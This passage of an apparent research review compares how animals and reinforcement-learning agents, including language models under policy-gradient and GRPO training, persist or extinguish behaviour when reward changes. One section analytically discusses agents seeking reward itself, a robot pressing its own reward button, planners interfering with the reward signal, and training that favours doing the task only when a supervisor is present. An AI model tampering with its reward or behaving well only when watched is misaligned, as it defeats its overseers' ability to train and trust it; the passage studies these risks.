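- The rat tends to repeat whatever it did on the previous trial.

With these changes, the model assigns everything in the gradual schedule to one cause that is becoming less dangerous. In the reverse schedule, four safe tones follow the first shock, and the model infers one dangerous cause and one safe one. After 30 days, both are about equally far in the past, so the dangerous cause becomes plausible again and fear returns. Reminder shocks bring the fear back more directly.

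Song and colleagues show that the model no longer fits some part of the data if any one of its assumptions is removed. This makes the model precise, but supports it less than a successful prediction would have, because they chose the assumptions after seeing the results and adjusted the settings to fit. Even with these adjustments, the simulated reverse group showed no overall rise in fear, whereas the real group did.

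The PREE depends on missing rewards during training, whereas gradual extinction depends on occasional rewards (or shocks) while the behavior is being removed. In the models, both effects depend on how sharply the animal can distinguish the old conditions from the new. The models also suggest that speed and permanence can conflict, because an abrupt change stops a behavior quickly but may leave it stored, while a gradual change takes longer but may alter the behavior itself.

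### Learning to expect a missing reward

The models so far explain little about the within-subject experiments, in which the PREE sometimes reverses. Lowe and colleagues designed theirs to explain both the PREE and its reversal. Instead of a single value, it tracks how large the reward is when it comes and how strongly the animal expects it to be omitted. Simple value learning gives a value of 0.5 both to a reward of 1 that comes half the time and to a reward of 0.5 that always comes. In this model, the two differ in size and in how often they are omitted. The learned size rises with reward but never falls when reward is omitted. Extinction happens because the animal comes to expect omission, which suppresses its expectation of reward.

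The animal can choose its response through a direct link from the signal to the response, or through expectation. In the second route, the signal makes the animal expect a reward or its omission, and that expectation has its own links to responses. An animal can therefore learn to press the left lever when it expects no reward, provided that pressing it in that state has sometimes earned food.

In Kruse and Overmier's experiment, each sound had its own correct lever. During training, only the sound with unreliable food made the rats expect an omission, so they came to associate that expectation with that sound's lever. When the food stopped, the rats came to expect an omission after either sound, which made them favor that lever after both. Because it was the wrong lever for the reliable sound, accuracy after that sound fell quickly toward chance (50%), while accuracy after the unreliable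 sound lasted longer.

In Svartdal's task, the same rule was correct for both colors, but reward followed 80% of trials with one color and 40% with the other. Expecting no reward supports the same response to either color, so it gives the less reliable color no advantage. Responding to the color with the stronger history of reward can then persist longer, reversing the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). In simulations, the model reproduced both the PREE and its reversal.

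In the original rat experiment, Kruse and Overmier also trained some rats with reliable food after both sounds and others with unreliable food after both. They found no significant difference in extinction between these groups. This fits the explanation above, because expecting an omission doesn't favor either lever when both have the same schedule.

However, the model mainly explains which response the animal chooses, not whether it responds. A rat that keeps pressing but picks its lever at random would count as fully extinguished in this experiment but as highly persistent in an ordinary lever box. Lowe and colleagues also fitted the model to two experiments that differed in species, reward and procedure. A better test would give people a separate correct response for each color, which should turn Svartdal's reversal into an ordinary PREE if the model is right.

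### A gate in front of the response

*Expanding the role of striatal cholinergic interneurons and the midbrain dopamine system* (Crossley, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015) simulates neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. The model has two connections that change with experience. One links a signal to a response, such as pressing a lever. The other controls a gate, a group of neurons that normally fire steadily and block the response. In a rewarding environment, these neurons learn to pause, which opens the gate.

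Both connections depend on dopamine, which follows the prediction error. Better-than-expected outcomes raise dopamine and strengthen the connections, while worse-than-expected outcomes lower it and weaken them. The model's expected reward follows the same simple rule as the value at the start of this section, yet the model produces a PREE because expected reward determines how long outcomes remain worse than expected, rather than driving the response.

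Suppose the expectation has a learning rate of 0.1. When a reward is missing, dopamine in the model stays at zero as long as the animal expected more than 0.25. After continuous reward, the expectation starts at 1.0 and takes 14 misses to fall below 0.25. After 50% reward, it starts at 0.5 and takes seven. The continuously rewarded animal therefore spends twice as long with its dopamine at the minimum, which weakens the gate connection more and shuts the gate sooner. A high expectation makes the animal stop responding sooner in this model, whereas simple value learning assumes that the animal responds for longer when the expectation lasts longer.

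Crossley and colleagues gave simulated animals 300 training trials, with reward either every time or half the time, and then 300 trials of extinction. Responding declined more slowly after partial reward. This difference remained when they changed each of nine settings by 5%. It was more sensitive to the level of activity needed to trigger a response. Lowering that threshold by more than 10% removed the difference but didn't reverse it.

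A closed gate also protects what the animal has learned. Once the response is blocked, the neurons that would produce it stop firing, and their connection stops weakening. When rewards resume and the gate reopens, the response returns at almost full strength. This explains why animals usually relearn an extinguished response quickly.

The model also explains an exception. Woods and Bouton trained rats that earned food about every 32 seconds. During extinction, some rats got no food, while others still got it occasionally, at intervals that lengthened to about 16 minutes. The rats that got occasional food took longer to stop pressing, but they were also slower to start again when food became more available. In the model, the occasional rewards keep the gate partly open, so the response continues, mostly without reward, and the connection behind it gradually weakens.

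This is close to gradual extinction but works by a different mechanism. In the hidden-cause models, thinning out the rewards stops the animal from inferring a new situation. The gate model involves no such inference and requires only enough reward to keep the response exposed to further learning. Comparing gradual and reverse schedules could help separate these explanations, but Crossley and colleagues did not simulate that comparison.

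The gate model has more trouble explaining what happens when a block of continuous reward precedes extinction. Its expectation follows recent rewards, so a long enough block would bring every animal's expectation to 1.0, whatever its earlier schedule. Unrewarded trials would then disappoint all the animals equally. This is a deduction from the model's equations, and the connections might preserve some difference between the animals, but the model has no obvious way to produce the lasting effect that Jenkins and Theios found.

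### Whether the old behavior is erased or stored

The models that produce a PREE all make responding depend on how unusual a missing reward is, rather than on a single value that falls with each unrewarded trial. They do this through an estimate of the probability of a missing reward, a classification of the situation, an expectation of omission, or a dopamine signal that acts on a gate. Intermittent training makes a missing reward less unusual, so it delays the change in behavior without needing to strengthen the original learning.

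They disagree about what is left once the behavior has stopped:

| Model | What stops the response | What happens to the original learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple value learning | The value wears away | Extinction erases it |
| Change detection | The animal concludes that reward has become rarer or stopped | The record of earlier rewards remains, but no longer sets the current estimate |
| Redish and colleagues | The agent recognizes a new situation | The old situation keeps its values |
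| Cochran and Cisler | Belief moves to another hidden state | The old state changes little once the learner considers it inactive |
| Lowe and colleagues | The animal learns to expect an omission | The learned size of the reward never declines |
| Crossley and colleagues | The gate closes | The response connection survives, unless occasional rewards keep the gate open |

In hidden-cause models, an animal keeps its old learning intact if it infers a new cause for the missing rewards, but revises that learning if it attributes them to the old cause. Partial training makes revision more likely.

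Researchers have to measure how much of the behavior returns after they bring back the reward, change the surroundings or wait, because they cannot tell which account is right by counting responses during extinction.

Whether an artificial learner shows the effect should therefore depend on whether it has something like these additional mechanisms, since infrequent reward alone does not produce the effect in the simple value learner. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, need not include a change detector, a set of stored situations or a gate, though a large network might learn something that works like one of these.

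## Tests of whether a goal or a habit persists

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food stops may still want the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the movement out of habit, as when someone who has moved house drives to the old address. Counting presses during extinction can't distinguish these cases, but a different change, such as jamming the lever, could. Only a rat that was pressing for food would then have a reason to look for another way to get it.

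### The outcome-devaluation test

To tell a goal from a habit, researchers change the value of the food while the rat is away from the lever. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design. After training, the rat eats some of the pellets it used to earn and then gets an injection that makes it ill, so it learns to avoid them. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it has no reason to connect them. The lever then returns, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The pressing is goal-directed if the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, and a habit if they press just as much.

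The final stage has to take place without food. If presses still produced pellets, even a rat pressing out of habit could learn from the bad pellets to stop. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad.

A gentler version of the test lets animals fill up on the reward instead of making them ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes before each test to drink either the flavor they had earned in training or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had earned than after drinking the other one. General fullness can't explain this, because the mice drank similar amounts of both.

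*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the two results with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores one number for each action, the total reward it expects to follow. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it chooses. Suppose both value a press at 0.9 and the pellets then become repellent. The model-free learner still values a press at 0.9 until it presses and experiences the result. The model-based learner stops pressing because it predicts that a press will lead to a pellet, which is now worthless.

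### Ratio and interval schedules

The classic finding, from experiments that Dickinson and colleagues published in 1983, is that interval schedules promote habits and ratio schedules do not, even when both supply food at similar rates. Dickinson attributed this to how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of responding. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in ten, a rat that speeds up from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its food, from one pellet a minute to two. On an interval schedule, a common approximation for the rate of reward is

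r = 1 / (t + 0.5/B)

where t is the average interval and B is the rate of pressing. With an average interval of one minute, the same change in pressing raises the reward from 0.95 to 0.98 pellets a minute. The rat has little opportunity to notice that its pressing matters.

The same idea can explain why a goal-directed response often becomes a habit with overtraining. A practiced rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how changes in its pressing affect the food. Perez and Dickinson later built this idea into a model in *A theory of actions and habits*. In the model, the correlation between the rates of pressing and reward drives goal-directed control, prediction errors build up habit, and the response depends on the sum of their strengths.

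Daw and colleagues explain overtraining differently. In their model, the system with the more certain estimate controls the action. The model-based system makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain at first. But each step of looking ahead adds errors that practice doesn't remove, and the stored value eventually becomes more reliable for actions several steps from the food. When animals learn two responses for two different foods, they have less experience with each, and the model-based system stays in control for longer. This fits experiments in which rats with two levers or similar devices remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training.

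### Exceptions to the ratio-interval difference

Ratio schedules can also produce habits. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats earned sugar water with every fifth press of a lever that was always available. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Other rats were trained on the same ratio, but their lever appeared at the start of each trial and retracted when they earned the reward. These rats soon developed a habit.

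Interval schedules do not always produce habits. In *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement* (2010), researchers trained three groups of mice, each on a different schedule with an average interval of 60 seconds. The fixed schedule made a pellet available every 60 seconds. Every six seconds, the most random schedule had a 10% chance of making a pellet available. After two sessions, all three groups pressed less when they were full of the pellets. After four more sessions, only the mice on the fixed schedule still pressed less when full.

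The correlation between pressing and reward was similar in all the groups, which counts against Dickinson's explanation, but the time between a press and the next reward differed. Mice on the fixed schedule learned to wait and press mostly near the end of the interval, so their presses came closer in time to the food. The researchers suggest that longer gaps between pressing and reward promote habits.

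The mice then went through omission training, in which a pellet arrived every 20 seconds but each press restarted the wait. By the second day, mice trained on the fixed schedule had reduced their pressing more than mice trained on the most random one. Omission training is closer to retraining than ordinary extinction is, but every group had been rewarded intermittently, so the experiment only compares predictable with unpredictable timing.

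### Partial reinforcement and goal-directed behavior

However, in the most relevant experiments on partial reinforcement, Thrailkill, Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, on a schedule that made food available after 30 seconds on average. The rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. In sessions without separate tones, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit.

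The researchers noticed that their rats had earned food during only half the tones. They therefore compared rats that earned at least one pellet during every tone with rats that earned pellets during half of them, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought food and stayed goal-directed when only half did. The same happened with six-second tones and a much richer schedule. However, when the signal was the lever entering the box, both schedules produced a habit.

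(The unit of behavior matters here too. Most presses went unrewarded in both groups, so the schedule was continuous for only one of them if we count tones, and for neither if we count presses.)

Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to their behavior once they can predict its result. If food comes during only some tones, each tone is slightly surprising, so the rat keeps attending to its behavior. The mice on random intervals were also uncertain, but about when food would come within a long session, not whether a particular signal would bring any. This difference might reconcile the two findings, although no experiment here tested both kinds of uncertainty together.

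If the result with tones holds more widely, partial reinforcement could make a response last longer in extinction while keeping it sensitive to the value of the food. A rat might keep responding long after the food stops coming, but quit quickly once it dislikes the food.

The rate of reward complicates this further. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats on two levers that appeared one at a time. Each of the three experiments had 24 rats, and the researchers varied both the average interval and the number of rewards:

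| Experiment | Average interval | Approximate rewards per lever | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 700 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 235 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 235 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 700 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 seconds | 235 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 seconds | 700 | Yes |

Only frequent reward combined with long training produced a habit. The evidence for this is not strong, because the difference between the two groups in the first experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Earlier work had also found that behavior trained with infrequent reward could look habitual after moderate training and become goal-directed later. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward speeds up both goal-directed and habit learning, so the result depends on when researchers run the test.

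### Habits that become goal-directed again

A habit does not necessarily erase the goal behind it. Bouton describes rats that had pressed for one type of pellet until pressing became a habit. Their pressing became sensitive to devaluation again after either a single session with a different type of pellet or half an hour of eating unrelated pellets just before the test.

A change of surroundings had a similar effect. Rats kept pressing for devalued food in the box where they had developed the habit, but pressed less for it in another box. Bouton compares this with the way an extinguished response returns in new surroundings. A devaluation test therefore shows what controls a response in one setting. An animal that is insensitive to devaluation there hasn't necessarily forgotten what the response was for.

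### A model of habit by repetition

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an artificial agent that becomes less flexible with practice. It has two neural networks. The control policy, π, chooses the actions. The default policy, π₀, learns to copy the control policy but pays a penalty for complexity, so it tends to keep only simple, frequent patterns. Training aims to maximize

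E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

Here E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) is how far the control policy departs from the default, and λ sets the weight of the penalties. The agent therefore incurs a penalty whenever it acts against its habits.

The researchers tested the agent on a bandit task, in which it repeatedly chooses between actions with different payoffs. Pressing a lever had a 50% chance of paying 1, and an alternative called "leisure" always paid 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped paying. In one version leisure still paid 0.1, and in another it paid 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.6. After 750 more trials, the researchers measured how likely the agent was to press the lever.

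The agent persisted more after a longer first phase. Early on, the default policy had little bias toward the lever, so the control policy could switch freely. After long training, the default policy was biased toward pressing and pulled the control policy back toward pressing too. Removing the default policy weakened the effect.

The equations show how strong this pull can be. In this task the penalty for departing from the default has a weight of 0.1. If the default stayed fixed, the best odds of pressing would be

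default odds × e^((lever reward − leisure reward) / 0.1)

Suppose that the default presses 95% of the time, the lever pays nothing and leisure pays 0.1. The control policy's best choice is then to press 87% of the time. With a default of 50%, it would press only 27% of the time. If leisure paid 0.6 on average, even the agent with the 95% default would do best to press less than 5% of the time, though it would first have to try leisure often enough to discover this. (These figures come from the formula and are not simulation results. In the full model the default also changes, so pressing can fade over time.)

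The simulation varied the length of training but not the reliability of the reward, so it doesn't test the PREE. The objective suggests that a lever that always gave a reward would build up a default at least as quickly as one that sometimes did, which would produce the reverse of a PREE. But the networks also receive the previous reward as an input, so they might learn to detect when rewards stop. A comparison between 50% and 100% reward would be easy to add.

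### Whether reward becomes the goal

Animal researchers can treat food as the rat's goal because the rat eats it. But an artificial agent's reward is a number the training program uses to adjust the network, and the agent itself might not use it.

The online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained with model-free policy-gradient methods will usually end up pursuing something other than reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about trash and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the processing that recognizes trash and moves it. The update doesn't require the network to represent the button or to prefer that someone press it.

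If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But a robot that already cares about clearing trash would have a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it less likely to clear trash in the future. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

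The essay argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such. Training also selects equally for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training can't distinguish an agent that seeks reward from one that seeks red objects.

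The essay also originally claimed that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. According to a later correction, this is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, and reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The weaker claim still supports the main argument, because an action can become more likely without the agent wanting reward.

Persistence depends largely on whether the robot wants reward or wants trash in bins. If it wants reward and can tell that the rules have changed, it has a reason to drop the old task as soon as another one is rewarded. A robot that wants trash in bins has no such reason, and will change only as further training alters the network.

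Intermittent reward could also affect which goal develops, because the robot sometimes clears the trash and gets nothing. If the reward depends on something the robot can observe, such as whether a supervisor is in the room, training can favor a policy of clearing trash only when the supervisor is there. If the omissions are random and the robot can't observe anything that predicts them, it has no such pattern to learn. This is a deduction from how the training works, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

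### The maze network

Experiments with a small maze-solving network show how training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained the network to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner were almost the same behavior until researchers moved the cheese out of that area.

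To analyze what the trained network did then, Peli and a colleague ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A statistical model using three distances predicted its destination correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the more common outcome.

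The network was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was few steps from the point where the routes separated, and when it was close to the top-right corner in a straight line. A third distance, the straight line from that point to the cheese, may not matter, since leaving it out made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. When the researchers edited mazes to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network became less likely to head for the cheese.

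These results are hard to explain if the network has one fixed goal. They also don't fit an agent that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and prefers to reach them sooner, because its choices should depend on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. Peli suggests that the network contains several tendencies, each of which becomes stronger in situations that resemble those where training reinforced it. A more complicated single goal could also fit the results. For example, if being near the corner is valuable in itself, cheese near the corner would be more attractive.

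The exact influences are uncertain because the distances are correlated and the researchers describe their methods as not fully rigorous. It is clearer that the network's behavior was mixed, since training on the cheese produced a policy that often pursued the cheese's usual location instead. The researchers did not vary the reward schedule, and they kept the weights fixed throughout the tests, so the experiment shows what a trained policy pursues but not how hard it would be to change that by retraining.

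### Agents that represent reward

A small network may be a poor guide to more capable agents. A commenter on Peli's analysis was unsure whether a larger network with enough training could learn an explicit method for finding paths. But the commenter predicted that, as networks get better at the task, describing them as cheese-seekers will become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of separate tendencies.

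A more capable agent might also learn to represent reward itself. A model-based agent may have a component that predicts reward and a planner that searches for actions with high predicted reward. If the planner can consider actions that interfere with the reward signal, it may choose them. *Reward is not the optimization target* accepts that some theoretical agents maximize reward by design, and that training on many different tasks could strengthen reward-seeking because the tasks have reward in common.

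The essay replies that the agent will probably learn to value other things first. By the time the agent understands reward well enough to pursue it, it will have reasons to protect those values, so reward should be at most a secondary motive. The essay's main example is people, since many care about pleasure but few care only about that.

This reply depends on the order in which an agent learns things. An agent that starts with no knowledge may well learn about trash before it learns about reward. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and the essay doesn't analyze the effects of that earlier training. The argument therefore shows that reward doesn't have to become the goal, but it gives little basis for estimating how often it will.

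### What a test of goal persistence would need

A test of goal persistence would have to combine the reward schedules of extinction experiments with a way to find out what the agent is pursuing. Suppose researchers train two groups of agents to fetch a red ball that is always in the left corner of a room. One group gets a reward for every delivery and the other for a random half of them. Training continues until both groups fetch the ball equally well. Separate comparisons match the groups on the number of deliveries or the number of rewards.

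The researchers would then freeze the weights and move the ball. An agent that still goes to the left corner has learned a route or a place, while one that goes to the ball's new position has learned something closer to the intended goal. Blocking the usual route would show whether the agent can find another way to the ball.

An equivalent of the devaluation test needs an input that can change what the ball is worth. For example, the agents could learn in other tasks that a black mark makes an object worthless. The researchers would then put the mark on the red ball and see whether the agents stop fetching it, without giving any reward that could teach them to stop. A control group would see the mark on an unrelated object. This part of the test doesn't work for an agent that can't use such a mark, because its failure to respond would be little evidence about its goal.

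Next, the researchers would unfreeze the weights, reward the agents for fetching a blue ball instead, and repeat the tests at intervals. This would show whether partial reward had made the agents slower to stop taking the old route, pursuing the red ball, or both. Some tests should use rooms the agents did not see during retraining, because an agent that fetches the blue ball in the retraining room may still go after the red one elsewhere.

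## What training algorithms do when reward changes

How quickly an agent would switch from fetching the red ball to fetching the blue one depends partly on the rule that updates its network from rewards. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. For a policy with only two actions, we can work out on paper what these methods do when reward stops or moves to the other action. Researchers have tested some of these results, mostly on small simulated policies.

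### A policy with two actions

Call the actions "old" and "new". The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which is the strength of its preference for the old action. The probability of choosing the old action is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is a softmax policy with two actions. A preference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, the rule on which later methods build. After each choice, it changes the preference by

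Δθ = α(r − b)(y − p)

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, b is a baseline, and y is 1 if the policy chose the old action and 0 if it chose the new one. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the choice the policy just made.

### When all reward stops

Without a baseline, a reward of zero makes the whole update zero, so a policy that chose the old action 90% of the time will keep doing so however many times it fails. Williams notes that one version of REINFORCE is the same as an older scheme called linear reward-inaction, in which an unrewarded choice changes nothing. Another scheme, reward-penalty, also weakens choices that go unrewarded. Once reward stops, it changes p, the probability of choosing the old action, by an average amount proportional to 1 − 2p, which pulls the policy back toward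 50%. The choice of update rule can therefore determine whether the old behavior extinguishes at all.

Adding a baseline does not produce extinction on average, to first order, even though outcomes fall below the baseline when reward stops. Suppose the policy chooses the old action with probability p = 0.9, and the baseline is the value of the situation, also 0.9. When reward stops, every choice turns out 0.9 worse than the baseline. Choosing the old action lowers the preference for it by 0.09α, while choosing the new action, which happens 10% of the time, raises that preference by 0.81α. The expected first-order change is therefore zero, because 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.1 × 0.81.

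Individual updates still make the preference drift, but the drifting doesn't last because the baseline falls toward zero, much as value decays in the simplest model of extinction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline that loses a tenth of its value after each choice, the typical total drift would change a 90% choice probability by only about half a percentage point, so the behavior persists after the expectation of reward has disappeared.

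GRPO gives the same result more directly, because it makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. For a problem that the model solves with probability q, the chance that all G attempts get the same score is

qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to a language model's success rates on 215,608 math problems. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of groups would produce no update. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a model on grade-school math with groups of four and found that 69% of groups produced no update. Both figures include groups in which every attempt succeeded.

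Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, whatever the rest of the group does. With groups of four, this raised test accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. It would not produce extinction in the two-action policy, however. If every choice fails, a constant −1 acts like a baseline, and its average effect is again zero. (This is a deduction from the update rule, which Nie and colleagues did not test.)

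### Entropy bonuses, reference models and noise

Training often includes terms unrelated to task success, and these can change the policy after reward stops. For example, an entropy bonus favors policies that spread their choices across actions, so in the two-action case it pulls p toward 50%.

A KL penalty charges the policy for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

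π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of response y, r(y) is the reward for that response, τ is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every response earns the same reward, the exponential term cancels, leaving only the reference model. Continuing to train with the penalty but no reward should therefore eventually undo the learned behavior, which is the closest thing to extinction in these methods.

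It may take a long time. For the exact penalty, the average pull on the preference is

τ × p(1 − p) × (θ − θ_ref)

Suppose the reference model chooses each of two actions half the time. The pull toward it is less than a quarter as strong on a policy that chooses one action 99% of the time as on a policy that chooses it 90% of the time, even though the 99% policy is further from the reference model.

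How the penalty is implemented also matters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, estimates the penalty from the model's own samples. Differentiating that estimate gives an average pull of τ(p − p_ref), which doesn't fade as the policy becomes more certain. But if the policy chooses the old action 99% of the time, about 99% of this pull comes from the rare samples of the new action. A short run that happens to contain none of those samples would produce almost no pull.

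A KL penalty can also preserve the old behavior. In an iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current policy between rounds. Suppose the policy chooses the old action 99% of the time when the reset happens, and only the new action earns a reward of 1 afterward. With τ at 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, the best policy almost always chooses the new action. With τ at 0.2, it does so only 60% of the time. (These figures come from applying the formula for π* to unscaled rewards.) Some recent methods omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to encourage exploration, so nothing in its training objective would pull the model back toward its starting point.

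Replacing the reward with random noise is different from stopping it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over reports that random rewards greatly improved some models' math scores. One proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards might then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Other findings conflict with this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that random reward will leave a behavior unchanged.

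The zero-change results also assume that each update uses fresh attempts from the current policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed under sparse end-of-task reward when its KL penalty was removed, and that errors increased as training continued. The penalty had kept the policy close to the version that produced the attempts, which mattered because training reused each batch several times. A real training run can therefore change a behavior when the simple equations predict no change. Training on other tasks can also change the behavior, because the tasks share weights.

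### When reward moves to the new action

Now suppose that the old action earns nothing and the new action always earns 1. The average change in the preference is

−α × p(1 − p)

p(1 − p) is 0.09 for a policy at 90% and 0.0099 for one at 99%, so the preference starts to move about nine times more slowly at 99%. The probability itself starts to fall about 83 times more slowly, because a given change in preference also changes the probability less near certainty. The policy is slow to change because it can benefit from the new reward only when it tries the new action, which a policy at 99% does once in a hundred choices.

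Adding up the average changes, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives the number of choices each policy needs to get back to 50%:

| Starting probability of the old action | Choices needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 133 |
| 99% | 1,082 |
| 99.9% | 10,128 |

Researchers call a policy saturated when it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) simulated a saturated policy in a task with three actions. The policy started with a preference of 10 for a worthless action and 0 for each of the others, one of which had an average reward of 1. The standard method learned nothing in 1,000 choices, as expected, since a policy with those preferences has less than a 5% chance of trying the good action even once in that many choices.

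The researchers also let saturation develop naturally. An agent learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and halfway through training they swapped the left and right actions. The standard method never recovered when it used the settings that had worked best before the swap. An entropy bonus didn't seem to help. In a second task, swinging a jointed arm, the standard method was at less of a disadvantage.

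### Why reliable reward can produce the more resistant policy

Saturation is a reason to expect the reverse of the PREE. Suppose two policies each start with a 50% chance of choosing the old action and make 1,000 choices, with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 and no baseline. One is rewarded every time it chooses the old action, and the other half the time. On average, the preference for that action grows by α × ρ × p(1 − p) per choice, where p is the chance of choosing it and ρ is the chance that it earns its reward. The reliably rewarded policy ends with a 98.9% chance of choosing the old action, and the other with 97.7%.

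If training then rewards only the new action, and does so every time, each policy on average retraces its training path backward. The reliably rewarded policy needs 1,000 choices to return to 50% and the partially rewarded one needs 500, even though the two differed by only about one percentage point at the end of training.

The result depends on giving both policies the same number of training steps. If the partially rewarded policy gets 2,000 choices, it also reaches 98.9% and takes as long to retrain as the other. In this model the schedule affects the result only through p, so an experimenter who trained both policies to the same probability would find neither a PREE nor its reverse.

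This derivation assumes a policy with one adjustable number. Two language models could choose the old action equally often and still differ in the weights that produce that choice, so matching their behavior might not make them equally easy to retrain. A test on language models would therefore need two comparisons, one between models trained for the same number of steps and one between models with the same performance. The equation predicts a difference only in the first.

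A different update rule can reverse the prediction. Garg and colleagues propose a method that changes only the preference for the action just chosen. When reward stops, the baseline is too high, so each update weakens that action. The policy chooses the old action more often, so that action weakens more on average and the policy becomes less certain. In the car task, the agent's choices did become sharply more random after the swap, and the agent recovered.

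The size of that push depends on the baseline. If two policies have the same p, the baseline is twice as high after reliable reward as after 50% reward, so the reliably rewarded policy initially loses its preference twice as fast. That would be a PREE, for much the same reason as in the gate model of the striatum, where a high expectation makes responding stop sooner. Garg and colleagues did not vary the reliability of reward, so this prediction is also untested.

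### Groups and rare successes

The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure has −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38. The single success gets seven times as large a push as any one failure. (Without the division, the advantages would be 0.875 and −0.125.)

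Division therefore helps a rare new action, and Bay and Yearick worked out by how much. They proved that the update for a group with both successes and failures equals

σ × (average direction of successes − average direction of failures)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and a "direction" is the change in weights that would make an attempt more likely. In very large groups, the speed of change in the two-action policy is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). A policy at 99% then starts to move three times more slowly than one at 90%, instead of nine.

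Most of this benefit disappears at realistic group sizes. With groups of eight, a policy that takes the old action 99% of the time produces no new action in 92% of groups, compared with 43% for a policy that takes it 90% of the time. Putting these probabilities into Bay and Yearick's formula gives the 99% policy a starting speed about eight times slower.

They tested their equations on 6,000 simulated two-action policies, with starting success rates taken from the math problems. The share of groups without an update closely matched the prediction throughout training. The quarter of policies that started with the lowest success rates reached an average of 99% with division and 88% without it. These policies were learning for the first time, but the same mathematics applies to a policy that has to abandon a saturated action.

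The same formula implies that unreliable reward slows saturation under GRPO. In a group with seven old actions and one new one during the original training, the push toward the old action is 0.33 if every old action earns a reward, but averages only 0.12 if each earns it half the time. When all eight attempts choose the old action, unreliable reward can still reward some and not others, but the attempts are identical in the two-action policy, so their updates cancel. Language-model attempts differ in wording and reasoning, so the update would reinforce whatever incidental differences the rewarded attempts had. These results are also deductions.

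### Shared skills and several alternatives

A network can do better than the two-action policy because success on one problem can change its behavior on others. In most training runs of the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model learned to switch tools either for all nine rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the other tool for one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

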